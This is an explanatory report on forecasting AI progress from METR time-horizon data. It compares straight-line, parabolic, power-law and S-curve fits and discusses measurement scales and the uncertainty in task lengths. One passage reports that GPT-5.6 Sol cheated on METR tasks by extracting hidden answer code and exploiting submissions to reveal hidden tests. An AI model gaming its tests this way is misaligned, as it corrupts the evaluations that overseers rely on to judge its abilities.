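The within-curve part also includes some uncertainty about shape, because the parabola and the power law each have an uncertain parameter for how strongly the trend bends. The straight line has no such parameter, and its variance alone is about a third of the three-curve total at one month and about a sixth at 125 years. These fractions give a better idea of how much uncertainty a forecaster leaves out by reporting only the straight line's interval.

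Climate scientists divide uncertainty in a similar way. The supplement to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) separates the variance of a climate variable into fluctuations within each model, differences between models and changes over time in the models' common average. The analysis first subtracts each model's average over time, which removes any differences in their general levels. Similarly, all three curves in the worked example started from the same horizon and doubling time, so the example measured only how their forecasts differ.

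This calculation leaves out the S-curve because its crossing date has no finite variance. If there is any chance that the trend never reaches the threshold, the average crossing date is infinite, and distances from an infinite average are meaningless. Replacing "never" with a distant year would make the result depend on an arbitrary choice of year. For the 125-year threshold, with equal weights on all four curves and the S-curve treated as never crossing, using 2060 gives a standard deviation of about 13 years, while using 2100 gives about 30 years.

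The median crossing date is finite as long as the probability of never crossing is below one half. With four equally weighted curves, the median date for the far threshold is about late 2031, compared with late 2030 for the three curves that cross it. But the probability of never crossing is about a quarter, so a 95% interval has no upper end. Forecasting the log horizon on a fixed date would solve this problem for the S-curve, whose horizon is always finite, but would create the same problem for any curve that reaches infinity before that date.

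### Uncertain human times

All of Moss's intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, and so do the variance shares calculated from them. He says this makes the intervals too narrow. The human times determine where each task lies on the scale, so errors in those times affect the estimated horizons and the trend through the horizons.

These errors are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between about a third of the task's true length and three times that length. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Of such estimates, 80% are within a factor of four of the true length. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, where more information would help the forecasts most. In the discussion below Moss's post, a statistician who works with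 METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times.

Lazic and Williams observe that modelers almost always ignore errors in their data, including in the variables they predict from. One reason is that a model fitted to noisy inputs can still be right on average when it predicts from equally noisy inputs. This gives little reassurance here because the threshold is a true length of 167 hours or 125 years, not a noisy measurement. Even a forecast that is right on average can have intervals that are too narrow.

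The errors probably also exaggerate the horizons of the strongest systems, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high. METR tried to estimate this effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a case with no error. For the standard logistic model, this reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

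If the doubling time stays at 4 months, starting from 7 hours 38 minutes delays each crossing by less than three months. But the correction lowers the newest points while making little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5, so the trend is less steep at the end and bends upwards less. An error in the human times could therefore shift the far dates more by changing the curve's shape than by changing its starting level.

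The remedy is to treat each task's true human time as another unknown and estimate it along with the others. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, did this in a reply to Moss's post, using the times of individual human attempts. He found that very long times were more common than the usual log-normal distribution predicts, so occasional large errors are part of the problem. Increasing the assumed error in the expert estimates barely changed his results. He plotted forecasts for four curves up to 2029 but gave no crossing dates, so it is unclear how much wider the intervals in Moss's table should be.

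## Why can the data not pick the curve?

Moss's four curves give forecasts that differ by years, but they predict METR's existing results almost equally well. He scored them by expected log pointwise predictive density, estimated by leave-one-out cross-validation (ELPD-LOO). This method predicts each observation from the others, takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, and adds up these logarithms. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points.

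Whether a 6-point difference between two scores is large depends on the standard error of that difference. Software for comparing models reports this error with the difference, as in the worked example on the energy content of milk in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*. Moss gives a standard error for each score instead, which is less useful because much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. It cancels because all four models are predicting the same set of results and tend to predict poorly on the same tasks.

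The four curves differ even less in calibration. Each has a Brier score of about 0.067. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

The random term $u_i$ helps explain these near-ties because it lets each system depart from the trend. If the observation left out is one system's result on one task, the system's other results show how able it is, so the trend adds little to the prediction. A harder test would leave out all results from the newest systems and compare how well each curve predicts them.

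A METR researcher reminded Moss of the older data, which go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss merged the old and new data and refitted all four curves. Their scores were even closer, within about 3 points. However, the older systems put a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve follows well.

The data do contain some information about the curve's shape. The posterior for Moss's power law favors speeding up over slowing down, and he concludes that the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth, at least under this model. It is still unclear what kind of acceleration the systems have shown and whether it will continue.

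### METR's own comparison

Kwa and colleagues compared how well an exponential, a straight line in hours and a hyperbola fit the time horizons of systems released from 2019 to early 2025. Only the exponential fits well. A straight line rising to o3's horizon of 110 minutes over six years would put GPT-3.5, released in 2022, at nearly an hour. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-3.5's horizon as about 30 seconds.

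The hyperbola's poor fit is strong evidence against a sharp acceleration, but weaker evidence against a gentler one. In an ordinary hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The horizon doubled almost 12 times in the six years between GPT-2 and o3, and under that rule the first doubling alone would have taken about three years. A curve whose doubling time shrinks by 10% with each doubling accelerates far more gently, and the comparison did not include one.

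On its web page of current measurements, METR calls the logistic S-curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. In its paper, METR instead argues that an early S-curve resembles an exponential, which is the better argument. The data don't show where the ceiling is, and METR warns that small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Ge and colleagues likewise say that they fitted their S-curve to locate an inflection point rather than to forecast.

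### How much data it takes to see a bend

To calculate how hard a bend is to detect, suppose $n$ systems are evenly spaced over $S$ years and scatter around the same parabola, $y = a + bt + ct^2$, with a standard deviation of $s$ doublings.

A straight line can absorb most of a parabola. Over a window of $S$ years, what remains after fitting the best line has a typical size of $cS^2/\sqrt{180}$, or about $cS^2/13.4$. The standard error of $c$ is therefore roughly

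$$\text{SE}(c) \approx \frac{13.4\,s}{\sqrt{n}\,S^2}.$$

With 14 systems over two years and a scatter of 0.4 doublings, this is about 0.36.

For comparison, suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the horizon currently doubles $v$ times a year, the growth rate rises by about 10.5% with each doubling, or by $0.105v^2$ over a year. The slope of the parabola rises by $2c$ a year, so

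$$c \approx 0.053\,v^2.$$

At METR's doubling time of 131 days for systems since 2023, $v$ is 2.8 and $c$ is about 0.41, only slightly more than one standard error. A forecaster who required two standard errors before accepting that the trend bends upwards would miss this acceleration about four times in five. Over the two years, the parabola stays within 0.27 doublings of the best straight line, a difference of at most about 20% in the horizon.

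More systems help slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. Twice as many systems over the same two years would cut it by less than a third, while twice the period with the same number of systems would cut it by three quarters. The length of the period matters because it contains more doublings. Substituting $N = vS$, the number of doublings in the data, gives

$$\frac{c}{\text{SE}(c)} \approx \frac{0.053\,N^2\sqrt{n}}{13.4\,s},$$

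and calendar time drops out. With 14 systems and the same scatter, the 10% rule reaches two standard errors only after about 7.4 doublings. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon doubled 6.5 times between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

The same reasoning explains another of Moss's results. He also tried a finite-time blow-up curve, and the posterior for the blow-up date hardly moved from the prior. Near the middle of the data, the bend in such a curve is

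$$c \approx \frac{v}{2T},$$

where $T$ is the time from the middle of the data to the blow-up. With $v$ at 2.8, a blow-up after 4 years gives a coefficient of 0.35, and one after 20 years gives 0.07. The gap between them is 0.28, less than one standard error in the two-year example. Moss left the choice of priors to AI coding tools and thought the results reasonable, so a blow-up date taken from this posterior would largely repeat their choice.

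A longer series would make acceleration much easier to detect, but only if one process governed the whole period. For 20 systems over six years, the standard error falls to about 0.03. At METR's original doubling time of 207 days, the 10% rule implies a coefficient of about 0.16, or nearly five standard errors. But if growth sped up just once during those six years, the fitted parabola would also have a clearly positive $c$, and the forecaster could mistake a single change for continuing acceleration.

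These results all depend on the assumed scatter of 0.4 doublings. METR's error bars for individual systems are a poor guide to that scatter, because much of the error shifts every system in the same direction. METR's published figures do allow a rough check. The straight line in the 2025 paper explains at least 96% of the variance in log horizon, which leaves at most 4% as scatter around the line. If the systems are spread evenly over almost 12 doublings, that scatter is at most about 0.7 doublings.

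The other check uses the seven systems for which METR's January 2026 table lists horizons on both the old and new tasks. A least-squares line through their log horizons leaves a scatter of 0.36 doublings on the old tasks and 0.60 on the new ones. These figures include any real bend that the line misses, so a scatter of 0.4 is reasonable but perhaps a little optimistic. With a scatter of 0.6, the standard error in the two-year example rises to 0.54.

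### A break in 2024

The kink in Moss's merged data also appears in METR's doubling times, which get shorter when the data start later. Each row of the table extends a straight line from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026.

| Data from | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours | Reaches 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | February 2028 | October 2033 |
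| 2023 | 130.8 days | June 2027 | March 2031 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | January 2027 | July 2029 |

Changing the starting year moves the near date by 13 months and the far date by more than four years, even though all three forecasts assume exponential growth.

Some statistical evidence supports a change in the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.006$). They still thought that noise might account for the faster growth, because there were so few systems, and they recommended a formal test for a change of slope. Their early work had shown that estimates from a short series can be sensitive to which systems are included. Nine systems from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 systems alone gave about three. The researchers then wrote tasks that take people only seconds, so that they could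 measure systems back to GPT-2.

Korenblit, the student who replied to Moss, fitted the broken line that Moss had skipped because it took too long to run. The break fell in early 2024, and the line was more than seven times as steep afterwards. Korenblit then weighted the broken and straight lines so that their mixture would predict best. The broken line received 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". Epoch AI also finds a break in April 2024 when it fits two slopes to its Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Growth on that index was about 90% faster after the break.

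Even if the trend did change in 2024, a sudden break is hard to distinguish from a steady bend. Suppose the horizon doubles every 8 months for two years and then every 3 months for two more. The parabola that best fits those four years differs from the broken line by at most 0.47 doublings, with the largest gap at the break. This gap is about the size of the scatter of individual systems.

Their forecasts soon diverge. At the end of the four years, the broken line has a constant doubling time of 3 months, while the parabola's is 2.4 months and still falling. Two years later, the parabola's horizon is 4.8 doublings higher, or almost 30 times as long.

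Real data from both sides of 2024 show the same problem. The table shows how far METR's seven systems typically fall from each of three fitted curves, measured in doublings and adjusted for the number of parameters. The parabola has three parameters, and so does the broken line, because its break is fixed at the start of 2024.

| Tasks | Straight line | Parabola | Line with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
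| Original suite (170 tasks) | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The parabola and the broken line, which both allow growth to speed up, fit better than the straight line on either set of tasks. But the parabola fits best on the old tasks and the broken line on the new ones, although the systems and release dates are the same. The main cause is two versions of GPT-4 released eight months apart in 2023. On the old tasks their horizons were 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, so growth was already under way and the parabola's smooth bend fits well. On the new tasks they were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so the horizon barely grew before rising steeply, and the broken line's abrupt change in slope fits better. Seven systems are too few for a serious test, and a best fit that changes with the tasks is weak evidence for either curve.

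The size of the acceleration also depends on the tasks. On the original suite, METR's doubling time was 165 days for systems since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024. On the new suite, the figures were 131 and 89 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, so errors in those times could also distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, as METR acknowledges in its January 2026 note.

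### The ceiling of the task suite

Every further doubling adds to $N$, which should make the curve's shape easier to see, but METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest systems. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that the system usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 take people 8 hours or more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five take 16 hours or more, and METR's March 2026 analysis puts none above 30 hours.

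Having too few tasks was already a problem at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post about the original suite, counted 14 tasks between one and four hours long and noted that one or two extra successes on these would noticeably lengthen a system's horizon.

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings. METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and David Rein, who works there, urged readers to believe it. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may therefore have been either real or a statistical artifact.

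A few tasks can shift this estimate considerably. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done much better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic, the developer, told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the scores appear legitimate to METR.

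Even very easy tasks can affect the estimated horizon. A few unexpected failures on short tasks make METR's fitted success curve shallower. With no very long tasks to constrain the other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR tested this by counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the system's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

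These errors affect the choice of curve because the last system in a series strongly influences the estimated bend. In the example of 14 systems over two years, measuring the last horizon one doubling too high raises $c$ by about 0.4, as much as the 10% rule would. Errors common to all systems would not have this effect, but errors at the top of the suite mostly affect the newest system. The reduction from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes is about three quarters of a doubling, so including a few public tasks could account for much of an apparent acceleration.

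With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rules became as important as the tasks. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it built exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

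The Decoder reports that METR's estimate of the model's horizon ran from 11.3 hours, when cheated attempts counted as failures, to more than 270 hours, when they counted as successes. This range is wider than the 3.8 doublings between 12 hours and a working month of 167 hours, the threshold that forecasters were trying to date. At the lower estimate the model is no better than Claude Opus 4.6, while at the higher one AI has already passed the threshold. METR considered none of the values a reliable measure and did not think the model was far beyond the best existing systems.

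Dropping unreliable points does not solve the problem. If forecasters leave out every system with a time horizon above 16 hours, their data end in early 2026 and the number of usable doublings stops growing. They could include Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, but METR gives its horizon only as at least 16 hours. That lower bound is compatible with a trend that continues at its old rate and with one that has sharply accelerated.

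In November 2026, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

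Longer tasks address the ceiling, but an exponential trend over a few more doublings could still fit a curve that bends gently or levels off much later. The new tasks may also shift the trend, as the move to Time Horizon 1.1 did. METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that called for judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

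## Does the shape depend on how capability is measured?

A forecaster chooses a unit of measurement before choosing a curve, and the unit affects which curve fits. Suppose the time horizon of the leading AI system starts at 15 minutes and quadruples every year.

| Year | Horizon in hours | Gain in hours | Doublings since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
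| 3 | 16 | 12 | 6 |

Progress speeds up when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings. A forecaster who expects the next year's gain to equal the last one will predict 28 hours for year 4 if she measures gains in hours, and 64 hours if she measures them in doublings.

Any increasing curve becomes a straight line on a suitable scale. An extreme example is to score each system by the date on which the frontier reached its level. The frontier then gains exactly one point a year, however fast AI improves. Nobody could forecast with this scale, because it has no values for levels that AI has yet to reach. Whether growth is exponential or superexponential therefore depends on the scale as well as on progress. Suppose the horizon has doubled once after one year, four times after two and nine times after three. The log of the horizon then follows a parabola, while the square root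 of the number of doublings follows a straight line.

The crossing date stays the same on a new scale if the forecaster converts both the curve and the threshold. It moves when she fits a new simple curve on the new scale, as with the two straight-line predictions above. If one measure grows exponentially, a second does too only if its logarithm is a linear function of the first's logarithm. For example, the square of the horizon would also grow exponentially, with half the doubling time.

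### How the two scales are built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises almost in a straight line on either side of its 2024 break, while the time horizon grows exponentially. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index. They modeled the score of AI system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

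where $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. They estimated all three from 1,324 scores, covering 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. No system has to take every benchmark, because the overlaps link them all to one scale. Release dates play no part in the fit.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks with different slopes. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a system needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI's slope is steeper.

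The zero point and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 on the original scale. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the ratio between them doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

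METR's model has nearly the same equation, with the log horizon in place of capability and the log of human time in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures or estimates the human times separately, which gives the scale its unit. Ho and colleagues found that the two scales are closely related. For systems with both measurements, the horizon in minutes is roughly

$$h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58),$$

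with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Since $C$ is in the exponent, a steady rise in capability makes the horizon grow exponentially. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 and implies a doubling time of about 4 months.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, one doubling of METR's time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points when the index was launched. In Epoch AI's data, the index rises from 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At 5 points per doubling, that 33.7-point gain corresponds to about a hundredfold increase in the time horizon.

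### Lewis's case against a privileged scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that neither picture is the true one. Claiming that capability is accelerating requires an *interval scale*, such as degrees Celsius, on which equal differences mean the same amount everywhere. Lewis thinks benchmarks usually rank AI systems correctly but do not establish how large the gaps between them are.

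He finds it implausible that hours measure capability on an interval scale. Claude Opus 4.6 has more than twice the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, so if capability were proportional to hours, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that AI time horizons may grow exponentially because of how human task times vary. Psychologists find that the time people take on a task varies roughly log-normally, and that differences in ability multiply that time. If the time rises exponentially as tasks get harder, the horizon of an AI whose ability improves steadily will grow exponentially.

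A different weakness of the index is that the gaps between its scores depend on the assumed logistic curve. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well ($R^2$ of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic). He thinks this is a fairly minor problem, because another curve would change individual gaps but leave the broad trend similar.

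Even with the logistic curve, the index has an exponential reading. Rearranging its equation gives

$$\frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}} = e^{\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}.$$

The left side is the odds of success, so equal gains in ECI multiply the odds on a given benchmark by equal factors. A reader of Lewis's essay similarly argued that ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units. This is compatible with Lewis's view that the data cannot determine which units to use.

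More troublingly, Lewis suspects that the acceleration in 2024 may partly come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. These models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks that test reasoning, which tend to have steeper slopes than older benchmarks. METR's suite similarly switches from very short tasks to longer ones near the point where its trend steepens, and he suspects the same effect may contribute there.

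He calls this far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may separate AI systems more sharply, and the statistical model estimates each benchmark's slope to allow for this. He also did not refit the index on older and newer benchmarks separately. Still, if the two measures share a flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence for a change in the trend than agreement between two independent measures would be.

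### The case for human working time

The time horizon can be a useful scale without being the only valid one. In its January 2026 note, METR defends it as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with humans. Readers can picture a task that takes a skilled person a month, whatever axis the forecaster uses. An ECI of 170 has no such meaning by itself, so a forecaster who uses the index must eventually convert it into something people care about.

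But hours are not proportional to practical value either. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs half as many human interventions, its failures will probably be more complex, so each intervention may take more work. OpenAI also found that a job's price did not correlate with the success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs. Price should be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's time, and METR has no explanation for the result.

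Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad measures, because people already care about things like unemployment. But extrapolating from them is still risky. One commenter agreed that revenue is a good measure but noted that Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years if its current trend continued.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's model assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in the reanalysis that found difficulty almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The simpler of their two models is

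$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the probability that system $j$ succeeds on a task that takes a human time $t$, and $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability. METR's assumption is that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a *monotone spline*, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can flatten but never fall. All 26 systems share the same curve, so $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one to each system.

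The second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and repeated attempts to have related outcomes. If a system's attempts at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Repeated attempts therefore provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. They scored the predictions using four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 scores in total. The baseline was a version of METR's model in which all systems share one slope, and it beat METR's original model on 11 of the 12 scores. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12.

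Much of the gain comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the uncertainty is too large to tell which model is better. For the strongest systems, the success curves are nearly identical, so the new method hardly changes the starting point of a forecast.

It matters more for what equal jumps in the horizon mean. Suppose each doubling of task length normally adds one unit of difficulty, but the whole range from 2 to 30 minutes adds only one. If the frontier gains one unit of ability every six months, its horizon doubles every six months until it reaches 2 minutes. Over the next six months the horizon rises fifteenfold, even though ability is still improving at the same rate, and then it goes back to doubling. In Nguyen and Fithian's fit, the step from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon likewise raises success rates much less than other steps do, at every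 task length they plotted.

METR's published plot seems to have largely avoided this problem by accident. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates with two constants, the estimates almost matched METR's horizons ($R^2$ of 0.996), a closer match than with their own recomputed horizons. They suggest that METR may have been measuring ability all along, because each system's estimate draws on its results across all tasks, including those outside the flat region.

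Any bend in METR's published trend therefore also appears in these abilities, and the flat region does not explain it. Lewis's suspicion about the benchmarks could still be right, because this model also assumes that all tasks separate strong from weak systems equally sharply.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They use release dates only to plot the results, so their model does not force growth to be exponential. But even if ability continued to rise steadily, the horizon would jump if difficulty again rose little with task length beyond the longest tasks METR has tested, and would stall if difficulty rose steeply there.

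### Shifts in level and changes in shape

Some measurement choices multiply every horizon by the same factor, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. With a constant doubling time $D$, multiplying every horizon by $k$ delays each crossing by

$$D\log_2(1/k),$$

whether the threshold is a month or 125 years. A negative delay means an earlier date.

METR's January note gives two examples of measurement differences that could shift the trend without changing its slope. Averaging human times with the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean would raise estimated task lengths by about 25%, which would bring every forecast date forward by just over a month if the doubling time is 4 months. Time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If they also doubled every 4 months, they would lag software by 21 to 27 months but follow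 a line with the same slope.

Other measurement choices affect new systems more than old ones, which can change the shape of the curve. METR's March 2026 study estimated the size of several effects. The last column of the table converts each effect into a delay, assuming the forecast starts from the newest system and the doubling time stays at 4 months.

| Choice or correction | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Delay |
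|---|---|---|
| Different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way |
| Different curve for success against task length | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 2.5 months |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly 5–10% either way for others | 3 months for Opus 4.6 |
| Correcting for errors in human times | About 30% shorter, possibly 0–60% | 2 months, possibly 0–5 |
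| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter | Less than a month |
| Removing a mistaken penalty on steep success curves | Up to 20% shorter | Up to 1.3 months |

The sample of tasks matters most because about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. The tasks differ in subject and in how "messy" they are, so an estimate depends heavily on which kinds are common at a given length. METR's bootstrap intervals include this uncertainty but not the uncertainty from the other choices in the table. Reasonable alternatives to those choices generally give estimates within the intervals.

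METR tried 11 alternatives to its usual success curve. Some allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and others let the data determine the shape. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 depending on the curve. One of the simplest changes, giving all systems the same slope, produced the best predictions for task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian later used this version as their baseline.

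A correction that applies only to the newest systems shifts distant forecasts more than near ones. Suppose the horizon doubles 6.5 times in the data, once every 131 days, and a correction shortens the last horizon by 20% but leaves the first unchanged. A line between the two then has a doubling time of about 138 days. If the last horizon was 12 hours before the correction, the forecast date for reaching 167 hours is delayed by about 2 months, and the date for 250,000 hours by almost 5. Shortening every system's horizon by 20% would delay both dates by about 1.4 months.

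### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Many uses of AI require more than a 50% success rate, so METR also reports 80% horizons. Moss argued that these were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. He distinguished the *typical* 80% horizon, the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, from the *marginal* 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length.

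Suppose an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. It might succeed 97% of the time on a much easier task of the same length, and 35% of the time on one that is harder by the same amount. Its average over the three tasks is only 71%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it, so the AI would need shorter tasks to average 80%. If its success rate on the task of average difficulty were 50%, the other two rates would be 88% and 12%, and the average would still be 50%. The two definitions therefore agree for the 50% horizon.

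For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss's model gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. He considered the marginal figure more useful because a user rarely knows whether a new task is unusually hard for AI.

Thomas Kwa of METR agreed that the marginal definition is the right one but said METR's method is already closer to it. METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so the variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss conceded that METR's figure was not the typical horizon but doubted that it was the marginal one either, because METR never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty.

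Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had used the marginal definition in his own Bayesian model. His 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were far shorter. Barry suspected that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. That would exaggerate the gap between the two definitions, and Moss expected it to shrink if he modeled the human times properly.

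For forecasts, this dispute is mainly about the curve's level. The table shows how much the marginal definition delays each of Moss's mean crossing dates.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 months later | 20 months later |
| Parabola | 11 months later | 10 months later |
| Power law | 14 months later | 12 months later |

The straight line's delay can be checked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose two horizons differ by a factor of about 26. That is 4.7 doublings, which take 20 months at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. The delay is shorter for the parabola and the power law because their doubling times are shorter by then. With the typical definition, switching from the straight line to the parabola brings the 125-year date forward by 34 months, which is more than even the longest delay.

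## How strong is the case for faster-than-exponential growth?

METR's measurements suggest that growth sped up around 2024, but they cannot show whether it will keep speeding up. Forecasters who expect further acceleration rely mainly on arguments about how AI develops. They argue that an AI able to do everything human experts can would have an infinite time horizon, that very long tasks require few skills beyond those needed for shorter ones, and that AI will speed up AI research.

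### What an infinite horizon implies

In the infinite-horizon argument, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do everything human experts can would have an infinite horizon, but an exponential curve is finite on every date. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend will be faster than exponential and will reach infinity on the date the system is deployed.

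The argument is valid but conditional, and it doesn't establish when the horizon becomes infinite or when growth becomes faster than exponential. A horizon that doubles every 4 months until 2050 and then jumps to infinity is as consistent with the argument as one that is already growing faster than exponentially. Eli Lifland, who led the AI 2027 timelines forecast, accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite. He thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely, but that judgment doesn't follow from the argument.

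The blog post *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that the argument somewhat begs the question. If superintelligence needs an infinite horizon and horizons grow exponentially, then either growth will speed up or the current path does not lead to superintelligence. The post leans towards the second conclusion. A forecaster who adopts a blow-up curve because she expects AGI soon would be reasoning in a circle if she then used the curve's date as evidence for that expectation.

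Very advanced AI also may not need an infinite horizon. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that a superhuman system needs only a horizon longer than one person could work in a lifetime. A 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, which is 12.7 doublings above a horizon of 12 hours. At a constant 4 months per doubling, that takes a little over four years, without faster-than-exponential growth.

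### Small errors on very long tasks

Whether any real system could have an infinite horizon depends on how its errors add up. Suppose a system makes fatal errors at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour of task length. It completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$p = e^{-\lambda t},$$

and setting this to one half gives a 50% horizon of

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so an error rate that halves at regular intervals produces exponential growth. The horizon is infinite only if the error rate is exactly zero. This relationship between error rate and horizon is roughly the philosopher Toby Ord's "constant hazard rate" model. The model implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found a quarter to a sixth, so it is only an approximation.

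*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* gives two reasons why AI fails at longer tasks. The solution may be too hard for it to find, or the task may have so many steps that it makes a random mistake on one of them. If difficulty is the obstacle, a sufficiently able AI will eventually find every solution that people can, and its time horizon will rise sharply. If random mistakes are the obstacle, the horizon stays finite and ordinary exponential growth is more likely. METR's eight-hour tasks are both harder and longer than its three-second ones, so it is difficult to tell which obstacle matters more.

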